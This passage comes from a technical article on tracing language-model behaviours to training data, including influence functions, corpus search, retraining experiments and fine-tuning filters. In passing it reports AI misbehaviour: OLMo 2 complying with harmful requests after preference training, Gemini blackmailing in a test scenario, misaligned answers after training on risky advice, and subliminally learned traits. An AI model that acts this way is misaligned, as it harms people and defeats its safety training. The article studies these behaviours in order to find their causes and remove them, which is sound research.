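| "I'm not playing anymore," not "I'm playing anymore" | 86% | 54% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?" not "Which ran girls?" | 59% | 45% | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| "The boy hurt himself," not "The boy hurt herself" | 75% | 50% | 12% | 20% | 30% |

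K-FAC did best on all four patterns, but about half or more of its top ten came from outside the removed set on every pattern except "there are" sentences. BM25 found the removed sentences every time for "himself" and "herself", which is unsurprising because the researchers had removed those sentences by searching for the same kind of words. BM25 was about as good as K-FAC on "which" questions and worse on the other two patterns.

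Many of the sentences outside the removed set were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it can help a model learn to match "boy" with a masculine pronoun. Sindlinger and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, in which William Dai and others removed influential sentences that lacked the pattern under study. This reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences, so at least some indirect evidence affects accuracy.

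The models' knowledge of facts was harder to trace. The researchers tested facts whose two names, such as Paris and France, appeared together in at least ten training sentences. They removed those sentences and, if either name was rare enough, all other sentences that mentioned it. The share of facts the model knew fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% with Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% with Wikipedia. For facts the model knew only when trained on all the data, both names appeared in at most 35% of the top ten sentences from Common Corpus and 26% of those from Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind.

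With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names. The researchers counted these as misses, although such sentences may make an answer more likely by making the name familiar. About 22% of the top sentences had no verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These reveal a flaw in the scoring, which scaled all gradients to the same length and so gave a single name more weight in a very short text.

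Subtracting the influence on an incorrect sentence made little difference for facts and two of the patterns, but it was essential for "anymore" and "himself". The bank's investigator should therefore measure influence on both "Your feelings are valid" and a drier reply to the same customer, and look for training examples that raise the probability of the sympathetic reply more. Otherwise the top-ranked examples may be ones that would make any polite reply more likely.

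The experiment has weaknesses that could make the methods look worse than they are. In a hand-checked sample, 38% of the sentences selected by the filter for "which" questions didn't contain the pattern, and the filter missed 38% of those that did. The researchers also used one seed per amount of data and shuffled the two models' training data differently, so some differences between the models may be due to chance. With Wikipedia, the model trained on all the data got 261 facts right that the model trained on less data got wrong, but the reverse was true for 158 facts. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing one answer can make another easier to choose, but random variation could also explain the 158. If chance also explains some of the 261, no method could trace those to the removed sentences.

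The choice of test questions also affected the results. When the researchers adjusted for sentence length in deciding which model preferred the correct sentence, fewer "himself" questions qualified and K-FAC's share rose from 30% to 46%. The largest model had only 356 million parameters, so these percentages may not apply to a modern assistant.

### Repeated facts and confident predictions

A training set often contains many examples that teach the same thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how this affects attribution by fine-tuning Qwen3.5 4B on invented facts, each about a made-up function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned these facts only from the fine-tuning documents. They varied the number of documents per fact and measured how many of a fact's documents each attribution method ranked at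 the top.

With one document per fact, EK-FAC found 70% of the documents and TRAK, another method based on compressed gradients, found about 90%. With 50 documents per fact, EK-FAC found 45% and TRAK less than 10%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced the share TRAK found to almost zero and also worsened EK-FAC's results. BM25 did well throughout because every function had a unique name. This would not help with the bank's phrase, which is made of common words.

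Each of 50 documents that teach the same fact should get a small score, but these documents also fell below irrelevant ones in the ranking. Yu and colleagues found two reasons for this. The usual score combines every token in a document, although only a few of them may contain the fact. The standard loss also produces a small gradient for any token that the model already predicts well:

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p))

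If the model gives the key token a probability p of 0.99, the factor 1 − p multiplies that token's gradient by 0.01. The tokens that state a fact therefore contribute less to the influence score when the model has learned the fact well.

Yu and colleagues therefore used the gradient of the log-odds, which lacks this factor, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, both changes together raised the share found by gradient similarity from 1% to 100%. Limiting the tokens without changing the loss gave 30%, and changing the loss without limiting the tokens gave 35%.

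They also ran a retraining test on an existing set of facts, removing the highest-ranked documents and measuring how much accuracy fell. The new loss increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. This is stronger evidence than the invented functions provide, because it shows that the documents affected the model's accuracy. Using only the top tokens made little difference in that test, so the best number of tokens seems to depend on the data. The experiments covered only single-token answers, and a habit of expressing sympathy may be spread across many tokens.

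### When methods disagree

Different methods often attribute the same behavior to different training examples. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared how 12 methods ranked 1,000 training documents for each of 35 models, made by fine-tuning seven base models on five datasets. The methods fell into four families, which used gradients, the model's internal states, separate models that measure similarity of meaning, or shared words.

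Rankings from different families had little in common. Even gradient similarity and an influence function that used the Hessian had almost no correlation on average. This doesn't necessarily rule out using gradient similarity, which takes less compute, as a substitute. In another test, Schoenegger and Roth used the difference between two documents' scores for a query under one method to predict which document another method would rank higher. Between methods in the same family, these predictions were consistently right more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement about the relative importance of documents.

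That interpretation may be too favorable. The test fits a separate prediction rule for each query, and the rule can reverse a method's ranking of documents if that improves the prediction. Two methods could therefore do well on the test while ranking documents in the same order for some queries and in opposite orders for others, which would also explain why their average correlation is close to zero. An investigator who had only the method that needs less compute wouldn't know which of its rankings to reverse.

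Two versions of the same method can also disagree. Sindlinger and colleagues ran several versions of K-FAC that compressed the gradients differently. On a small set of test sentences, the rankings from one version had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from the others. Yet that version was at most six percentage points behind the best one at finding the removed sentences. Many different lists can contain a similar share of relevant examples, so a high success rate doesn't mean that any particular example on the list was important.

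Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could misuse this disagreement by trying several methods and reporting only the one that supports the conclusion they want. The bank's investigator can reduce this risk by choosing a method before she sees any scores. If she can repeat the warm fine-tuning, she should also train some models without the top-ranked examples and others without the same number of random examples, using several seeds for each, and compare how often the phrase appears.

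## Tracing a fine-tuned model's output to pretraining documents

Even if the warm fine-tuning made the bank's assistant sympathetic, the words "Your feelings are valid" may come from the pretraining corpus. An investigator who has the corpus can search it for the phrase, estimate which documents influenced the reply, or train a model without certain documents. A search takes seconds, while retraining a large model can cost millions of dollars.

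### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading a whole pretraining corpus for every search would take too long. Infini-gram, a search engine from 2024, avoids this by building a suffix array in advance. This is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and the software can find them by repeatedly halving the section left to search. For a corpus of 500 billion tokens, this takes about 39 halvings.

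Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used infini-gram to build a tool that compares a model's reply with all of its training data. It works in four steps:

1. Starting from each position in the reply, find the longest stretch of text that appears word for word in the training data. Discard any stretch that lies inside a longer one.
2. Multiply the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens in the reply. This favors long stretches and rare words.
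3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Rank the documents with BM25, the keyword formula, by how well they match the prompt and reply as a whole.

The first step needs only one search per position in the reply. If the text from that position onward isn't in the corpus, the search ends between the entries just before and after it in alphabetical order, and one of those two shares the longest opening with it.

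For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents from pretraining, mid-training and post-training. Searches took an average of 4.5 seconds for replies of about 458 tokens. The results can show at which stage a text entered training. When OLMo solved a math competition problem, one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the post-training data. In a Tolkien-style story, the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" matched fan fiction about hobbits.

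OLMoTrace might not highlight "Your feelings are valid", because the second step tends to discard short phrases made of common words. The bank's investigator should instead use infini-gram to count the phrase separately in each stage's training data. If it appears in one of every 50 fine-tuning replies but only one of every million web pages, the fine-tuning data is the more likely source. Neither count would include text the model generated during reinforcement learning.

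### Why a match doesn't prove a cause

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents they retrieve as causes of the reply. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model would probably write it just as often if any one of them were removed. It might also put the same words together even if no training document contained them in that order.

A stricter test compares models trained with and without the text. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) gives a definition from 2023, called counterfactual memorization:

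mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Suppose models trained with a certain counseling page predict 90% of its words correctly, and models trained without it predict 85%. The page's counterfactual memorization is the difference, only 5 points, even though a search would find an exact match in the page for everything the first group reproduced.

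A document can also influence a reply without sharing its wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks up the match, leaving short fragments that many documents contain. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on passages of seven tokens, but it ranked the true source much lower on passages longer than 15 tokens.

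Retraining experiments show the same problem for facts. According to Yu and colleagues, researchers found in 2023 that BM25 was far better than TRAK, the method based on compressed gradients, at retrieving passages that state a fact. But retraining without TRAK's highest-ranked documents lowered accuracy more than retraining without BM25's. Some influential documents taught the model the usual form of an answer to that type of question rather than the fact itself.

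### Influence across two stages of training

Influence functions can identify documents that share no words with the reply, but the standard formula describes only one stage of training. It assumes that the model's weights minimize the loss on the data being studied. For pretraining data, the base model's weights come closest to meeting that assumption, but the reply came from the fine-tuned model, whose weights minimize a different loss.

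Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, point out a deeper difficulty. If the fine-tuning loss had a single lowest point, fine-tuning would end there from any starting weights, and no pretraining document could affect the result. In practice a neural network's loss has many low points, and fine-tuning usually ends at one near its starting weights. The researchers therefore add an assumption that fine-tuning minimizes its own loss plus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights:

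fine-tuning loss(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pre‖²

Here θ_pre is the pretrained weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. The derivation then has four steps:

1. Give a pretraining document z a small extra weight ε. As in the one-stage case, the pretrained weights move by dθ_pre/dε = −H_pre⁻¹ ∇loss(z), where H_pre is the Hessian of the pretraining loss.
2. At the end of fine-tuning, the gradient of the penalized loss is zero, so ∇fine-tuning loss(θ_fine) + α(θ_fine − θ_pre) = 0.
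3. This must stay true when the pretrained weights move, which gives (H_fine + αI) · dθ_fine/dε = α · dθ_pre/dε.
4. Solve for the movement of the fine-tuned weights. To estimate the effect of removing z from N pretraining documents, multiply by −1/N and by the gradient of the loss on the query q:

change in loss(q) ≈ (α/N) ∇loss(q)ᵀ (H_fine + αI)⁻¹ H_pre⁻¹ ∇loss(z)

The query's gradient comes from the fine-tuned model and the document's gradient from the base model.

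If the fine-tuning loss has curvature h in some direction, a fraction α/(h + α) of the document's effect in that direction remains after fine-tuning. With α at 0.01, about 1% remains where the curvature is 1, and 99% where it is 0.0001. The bank's warm fine-tuning probably has high curvature in the directions that control sympathy, so it would erase most of what a counseling page taught the model about when to sympathize, but barely change the page's effect on unrelated subjects.

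These fractions depend heavily on α. Raising it to 0.1 increases the surviving share in the first direction from 1% to 9%. But the real training had no such penalty, so α has no true value. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, leave out the α at the front of the formula because they only want to rank documents, so the bank can't use their scores to measure how much any document contributed. They keep the α inside the inverse, and its value can change the ranking.

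### Tests of the multi-stage formula

Chen and colleagues used small image classifiers to compare their estimates with the results of retraining. In one experiment, they pretrained a network to distinguish birds from frogs and fine-tuned it on eight other kinds of images. They then removed one pretraining image at a time and repeated both stages. When fine-tuning left the shared layers unchanged, the estimated and actual effects had a correlation of 0.62. When it updated those layers, as fine-tuning a language model usually does, the correlation was 0.40.

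In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.47 with the Hessians and 0.17 without them. Tripling the number of fine-tuning examples and steps reduced the influence of pretraining, lowering the average size of the scores from 0.22 to 0.15.

Bao and colleagues extended the method to language models with up to 3 billion parameters by using EK-FAC to approximate both Hessians. To check the added assumption, they measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights of two models and found a distance of at most 8% of the size of the pretrained weights. This makes the assumption plausible, but doesn't show that the fine-tuned weights would respond to a change in the pretrained weights as the formula predicts. The SOURCE method, which follows the training run, doesn't need the penalty, but its code wasn't available for comparison.

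Bao and colleagues mainly tested whether the method could find sentences that state a fact the model was asked about. It outperformed the one-stage formula and BM25 when the damping was small, though it still missed many of the sentences. With more damping, its advantage mostly disappeared. They had confirmed that almost 97% of the answers appeared somewhere in the pretraining data, but not that the model had trained on the particular sentences the method was meant to find.

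Finding relevant text isn't enough to trace an answer to its source. When asked where fortune cookies originated, the open assistant dolly-v2-3b answered China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence score describes them as "not a tradition in China" and mentions a similar cookie made in Kyoto in the 19th century. The article could still have made the answer more likely by associating fortune cookies with Chinese restaurants. But the researchers had scored only articles similar in meaning to the question, so the top result would have been relevant even if the influence scores were poor.

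### Facts and procedures

In 2023, Roger Grosse and others used EK-FAC to study models with up to about 50 billion parameters. They found that the most influential documents for smaller models more often shared wording with the output, while those for larger models were related to it more abstractly.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied the method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions, then scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on each answer. Scoring the whole corpus would have taken about as much computation as pretraining.

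| | 7-billion-parameter model | 35-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematics questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for calculating slopes in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

For mathematics questions, the influential documents often showed how to solve the problem without containing the answer. One was a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers, while most pairs of factual questions had no such overlap. Ruis and colleagues repeated the analysis with questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and the overlap mostly disappeared. The 5 million documents included the answers to some arithmetic steps, but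 these had little influence.

This is good evidence that these models learned procedures they could apply to new numbers. The factual results are harder to interpret. Each model had answered half of the factual questions incorrectly, which may have lowered the share with the correct answer near the top. The larger model's questions were also more obscure, such as the year a particular library opened. The sample had only 2.5 billion tokens, so it may have lacked the documents that mattered most for a rare fact. The researchers acknowledge that it could also have lacked important documents for reasoning, although they think this is unlikely.

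For an English question, some of the influential documents contained the answer in Spanish or Portuguese, so a search for the model's exact words would have missed them.

Ruis and colleagues ignored the influence of fine-tuning data. They took the query gradients from the fine-tuned models and everything else from the base models, which is equivalent to replacing the fine-tuning curvature in the multi-stage formula with a constant. They checked their scores by removing influential examples from a fine-tuning dataset and retraining, but they did not test the rankings of pretraining documents this way.

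### Retraining without the documents

Retraining measures the effect of documents directly, and repeating only part of pretraining takes less compute. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. They chose facts that a model had just learned at an early checkpoint, such as the capital of France. They then returned to the previous checkpoint, replaced certain documents, and trained again with the remaining data in its original order.

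Replacing documents that mentioned both names in a fact, such as France and Paris, lowered accuracy, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the learning completely, but required changing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the effect didn't come from general damage to the model.

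The documents that named both therefore helped, but the model could learn many of the facts without them. It may have combined information from several documents or relied on what it had seen before the repeated stretch, which was only 150 to 500 training steps long. The researchers left all the earlier data unchanged.

The same method works for habits, which are closer to the bank's problem. Nadkarni and colleagues tested whether the models linked a pronoun to a profession more readily when the pair fitted a gender stereotype. Swapping "he" and "she" in documents that mentioned the professions reduced this bias in both models.

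Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, changed the data in a much longer stretch of training. They trained an English model with 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, removing different text in each run. They tested each resulting model in Persian on 500 facts, with four plausible wrong answers for each.

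| Persian training data | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% |
| Full corpus | 0% | 46.6% |
| No sentences containing both the subject and the answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| No sentences mentioning the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Sentences mentioning the subject replaced with neutral ones | 8.1% | 28.0% |
| Random sentences removed, all relevant ones kept | 7.8% | 47.2% |

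Persian training raised accuracy by 20.6 points. Removing the sentences that contained both names eliminated only 6.6 points of this gain, while removing every mention of the subject eliminated 14.2. Removing 8% of the text at random had almost no effect. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned many facts from names in neighboring sentences.

Some of the remaining knowledge came from English. With no Persian mentions of the subject, the model answered 39.9% of questions correctly in Persian when it knew the answer in English and 24.4% when it didn't. Adding neutral sentences about the subject made the model less accurate than leaving the subject out.

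### Removing names from the whole corpus

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places and other entities in the training documents with labels such as "PERSON184". They trained pairs of models with up to 3 billion parameters, one on the original text and one on the anonymized version. In one pair with 1.7 billion parameters, the ordinary model had 33.8% accuracy on factual questions when the prompt didn't supply relevant text, and the anonymized model had 3.7%. When the prompt did contain the relevant information, the anonymized model was more accurate, at 45.6% compared with 38.9%.

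Cohen and colleagues also anonymized the test questions, which makes the collapse in recall less informative. No model could recall where "PERSON1" was born, whatever its training data. The improvement with supplied text is better evidence that training without names makes a model rely more on its prompt. Masking random words or shuffling the names produced much smaller gains. But the researchers changed almost every document at once, so their results can't show which documents a model learned a particular fact from.

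### What else removal changes

If a behavior disappears after a model is retrained without certain documents, those documents may not have taught it directly. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) finds that filtering a corpus can make a model lose a rare grammatical rule even if every example of the rule remains. The experiments used a model with 11.5 million parameters, so the effect may differ in large models. Removing whole documents is also imprecise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models can learn from short passages within a document, and removing a long web page because of one sympathetic paragraph also removes everything else on it.

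Random variation between training runs can also look like an effect of removing documents. When Yu and colleagues retrained a model on all the same data with a new random seed, it got right only about 86% of the facts that the original had gotten right. To avoid attributing the loss of the other 14% to missing documents, they compared models trained on reduced data with a model retrained on the full data, not with the original. Nadkarni and colleagues got slightly different results even when they repeated the same stretch of training, so they ran each version three to five times.

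An effect in a base model may also disappear during fine-tuning. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) cites an experiment by Minder and others in which changes to pretraining still affected behavior after identical post-training. However, their method also needed a later step to connect the changes to the assistant's persona. If the bank's investigator trains one model with the counseling websites and one without, she should give both the same warm fine-tuning before counting how often each writes "Your feelings are valid".

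## Tracing a behavior to fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, so an investigator can often score every example and repeat the fine-tuning with different data. These datasets are also a likely source of an assistant's manner. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The production and SFT-only versions behaved very similarly on safety tests, but the paper doesn't claim that this holds for other companies' models.

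The procedure has four steps:

1. Define the behavior with a set of test questions and a scoring guide, and measure it before and after fine-tuning.
2. Score every fine-tuning example for how much it seems to promote the behavior.
3. Remove or change the highest-scoring examples, and repeat the fine-tuning from the same checkpoint.
4. Start again from that checkpoint with the same number of random examples removed, and compare the results.

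The random removal is necessary because less training may make the model a worse assistant, which would weaken most assistant behaviors. The bank can follow these steps for its own warm fine-tuning, but only the model's developer can follow them for earlier training.

### Judges, probes and activation differences

The simplest way to score examples is to have a language model read each one and rate it against the scoring guide. This method doesn't require access to the weights, but it is unlikely to find a cause that a careful reader would miss.

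A probe classifies a model's internal states, so using one requires access to the weights. Rosser and Lee trained a probe for each behavior on answers written by the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, some strongly showing the behavior and others showing its opposite. They then scored each fine-tuning example by how far its average internal state lies in the probe's direction, much like a projection on a persona vector.

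Another method looks for examples that resemble the change fine-tuning made. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applies it to a flaw in OLMo 2 7B. After preference training, the model obeyed harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as writing a false message about a competitor in no more than 50 words. It had refused them before that training, and it still refused if the formatting instruction was missing. The researchers ranked the training data as follows:

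1. Collect 150 prompts that the model refused before preference training and obeyed afterward.
2. Run both responses through the earlier model and average its internal states over each one. Subtract the refusal's average from the other response's average, then average the differences over all the prompts.
3. For each training pair, subtract the average state for the rejected answer from the average state for the preferred answer.
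4. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their difference and the one from step 2.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The researchers then repeated the preference training with different data.

| Change to the 378,000 training pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
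| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs didn't lower the model's scores on tests of mathematics and instruction-following, but swapping the answers slightly lowered its mathematics score. The ranking worked better than a judge or a gradient method when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but worse when they removed the smallest number they tried. Scoring the whole dataset with the ranking cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

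### Influence on a trait

Influence functions usually start from one reply, so the training examples they rank highest may share its incidental content. In one example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a model answered a question about revenge with violent advice and some remarks about identity checks and free speech law. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

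Kowal and colleagues replace the loss on the reply with the model's projection on a trait's direction, v. If h is the model's internal state for a test prompt, the effect of removing training example z is

change in v · h ≈ (1/n) ∇(v · h)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss(z)

As before, H is the curvature of the training loss and n is the number of examples. An example that promotes the trait gets a negative score, because removing it would lower the projection. For the revenge question, this method picked out examples about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

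A faster version makes two simplifications. It ignores the curvature, and it assumes that a change to the model's internal states on a training example carries over unchanged to the test prompt. The score is then approximately

v · (h for the training answer − h for the model's own answer)

This score is high if training would move the model from its own answer towards one that shows more of the trait. Leaving out the model's own answer saves the time to generate it, but then an example can score highly even if the model would already have answered that way. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds without the model's own answers, 142 seconds with them, and 1,170 seconds with the full formula, not counting the time to estimate the curvature.

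Kowal and colleagues tested the methods by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on four datasets in which half the answers were harmful or wrong. Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the model's "evil" score more when the ranking came from concept influence than when it came from ordinary influence functions. The faster versions did well when the training data resembled the test questions. When the bad examples were faulty solutions to school mathematics problems, the shortest version sometimes failed completely.

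### A planted problem

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee tested four scoring methods on a problem with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model fine-tuned on this mixture gave misaligned answers to 18.7% of unrelated questions. For each method, they removed the 6,000 highest-scoring examples and repeated the fine-tuning.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers |
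|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97.3% | 0% |
| Known labels | 100% | 0% |

Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the gap between EK-FAC and random removal could easily be due to chance. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the risky advice than activation differences did but had a smaller effect, so the examples it missed probably mattered more than those activation differences missed. The judge had an advantage because reckless financial advice is easy to recognize.

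### Seven ordinary behaviors

Rosser and Lee then turned to behaviors that nobody had planted. They fine-tuned the mid-trained OLMo 3 7B with an adapter on about 25,000 examples, roughly 1% of Ai2's supervised fine-tuning data. They chose seven behaviors that were more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
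- leaning liberal
- favoring the Chinese government's positions
- validating the user's feelings
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

They wrote 100 test questions for each behavior and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers.

Removing the 10% of examples ranked as most responsible for a behavior generally reduced it no more than removing 10% at random, whichever method ranked them. Removing 25% didn't help much more. Refusal was the exception, and judges and probes were best at finding the examples responsible for it. Removing the examples a probe chose also seemed to reduce the use of ethical frameworks, but the resulting model scored like the mid-trained model on every other behavior too. The fine-tuning had failed to make it an assistant, so the drop wasn't evidence that the probe had found the examples responsible.

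The researchers also tested the bank's phrase, "Your feelings are valid". Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and 1.2% contained the word "feeling". Yet after they removed 10% of the data, the model wrote the phrase as often as before.

They also fine-tuned the mid-trained model on coding problems alone. This brought out most of the behaviors, though bold type and validating feelings were weaker than after the full fine-tuning. Refusal didn't increase, but it returned when the researchers added the examples that the judge or probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal. This is good evidence that those examples teach refusal, since both removing and adding them had the expected effect.

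In another test, the researchers deleted the asterisks that mark bold type from the training data, but the share of answers with bold type didn't fall. A reader who repeated this experiment with Claude's help reported in the comments that removing bold type from the right examples did reduce it. Removing it only from the coding examples, which the reader believed the researchers had done, did not. The reader also found bold type in 69% of the mid-trained model's answers, compared with 29% in the original study, possibly because the questions were different. If the higher figure is right, fine-tuning had less effect on bold type than the original figure suggests.

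### Why removing examples had little effect

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviors through weak signals spread across nearly all the data, so any large sample of it would teach them. Or the mid-trained model may already have the behaviors as part of an assistant persona that almost any fine-tuning brings out.

Two tests gave some support to the second explanation. One started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," and the other counted only its usable answers. Each change brought the model's scores closer to those of the fine-tuned model. The difference disappeared for some behaviors but remained for bold type, refusal and validating feelings.

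They also took answers from Ai2's published fine-tuned model, cut them off just before the behavior appeared, and had both that model and the mid-trained one continue them. Most of the behaviors appeared in both models' continuations. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, which suggests fine-tuning taught them. The second explanation doesn't fit the bank's phrase well, because removing examples didn't reduce it even though the mid-trained model seldom produced it.

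OLMo 3's mid-training data includes conversations similar to those in fine-tuning, so the researchers repeated part of the study with the model from before mid-training. This earlier model needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant, and then showed mostly the same behaviors. Removing the top 10% of examples reduced the validation of feelings more than it had in the mid-trained model, which suggests mid-training explains part of the original failure. But models with lower scores for a behavior often gave fewer usable answers too, so some of the reduction may come from worse training.

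One commenter proposed combining the two explanations. Fine-tuning could favor a persona that already has the behavior, and evidence for that persona could appear throughout the data in forms no reader would recognize. The commenter had seen a trait persist after the removal of every example that seemed likely to cause it. One of the researchers replied that an expert might still find a slight bias in each remaining example.

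The study has limits that could hide real effects. The fine-tuned model gave a usable answer only 49% of the time, half as often as Ai2's published version, and an adapter trained on 1% of the data may not learn rare habits as a model does in full training. With 100 answers per model, the researchers could reliably detect a change in a behavior that appears in half the answers only if the change was at least about 20 percentage points, although graded scores may be somewhat more sensitive. The judge was also instructed to ignore each example's topic and look for signs such as deference and hedging, so it may have missed examples in which the response simply comforts someone. The bank's investigator should therefore also try removing every example that contains the phrase, whatever its score.

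Removing training examples may work best for behaviors that depend on a recognizable kind of prompt, whereas sympathy and balance can appear in answers to almost anything. The flaw that Goodfire reduced was also a failure to refuse, and its training pairs directly contrasted refusing with complying. One of the researchers agreed, in reply to another comment, that their results don't apply to filtering pretraining data.

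### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

If an investigator deletes an example, the model's response to similar prompts depends on the remaining data. Replacing the answer instead gives the model a different one to learn. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) compares the two approaches in a study of several unwanted habits of Gemini, including doubting that the current year was really 2026 and blackmailing someone in an artificial test scenario.

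Researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. The model had both habits when trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but mostly lacked them when trained on the answers from OLMo 3's data. The prompts were identical, so the difference came from the answers.

The researchers then looked for smaller groups of prompts whose answers produced each behavior. For doubts about the date, they chose the 734 prompts for which either model's answer mentioned a date. Training on Gemini's answers to these prompts and OLMo's answers to the rest produced the habit, while swapping the two models' answers mostly removed it. But deleting the 734 prompts and training on Gemini's answers to the rest barely changed the habit. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

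An investigator who had only tried deleting these examples would have concluded that they didn't matter. The researchers suggest that milder forms of the habit in the remaining answers may be enough to produce it, or that training on those answers still favors a persona that has it. Many other changes also affected blackmail. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts that involved refusals increased it, so there may be no single group of examples responsible.

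*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested replacing the answers in fine-tuning examples chosen by EK-FAC. The paper mainly studied abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the researchers selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most strengthen abstention and the 2.5% that should most weaken it. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had small and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their answers with abstentions made the models abstain more, and replacing them with direct answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

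They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. The table shows safety scores out of 100 on two sets of harmful requests. "Selected" means the examples that EK-FAC predicted would most strengthen refusal.

| Change to 2.5% of the examples | HarmBench, selected | HarmBench, random | WildJailbreak, selected | WildJailbreak, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
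| Delete | 82.5 | 80.6 | 78.4 | 76.3 |
| Double the weight | 81.6 | 85.3 | 77.9 | 79.3 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 85.9 | 84.4 | 88.0 | 79.5 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 41.6 | 63.1 | 33.4 | 34.6 |

Rewriting the selected examples as refusals made the model safer on WildJailbreak, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests, lowering its score on a test of such requests from 51.6 to 25.2. Rewriting random examples as compliance reduced safety on WildJailbreak almost as much as rewriting the selected ones, which means the new answers caused much of that reduction, rather than the choice of examples.

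Luo and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting examples doesn't test what influence functions predict, which is the effect of giving an example's original text more or less weight. If the bank rewrites 2.5% of its examples in a drier style and the phrase disappears, it has found a way to fix the problem, but the original versions of those examples may have done little to cause the phrase.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

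Training on number sequences can give a model a preference for cats, as in one of the models that Minder and colleagues examined. Alex Cloud and others demonstrated this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Tell a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
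2. Discard any output that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, on the remaining lists without the system prompt about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favorite animal.

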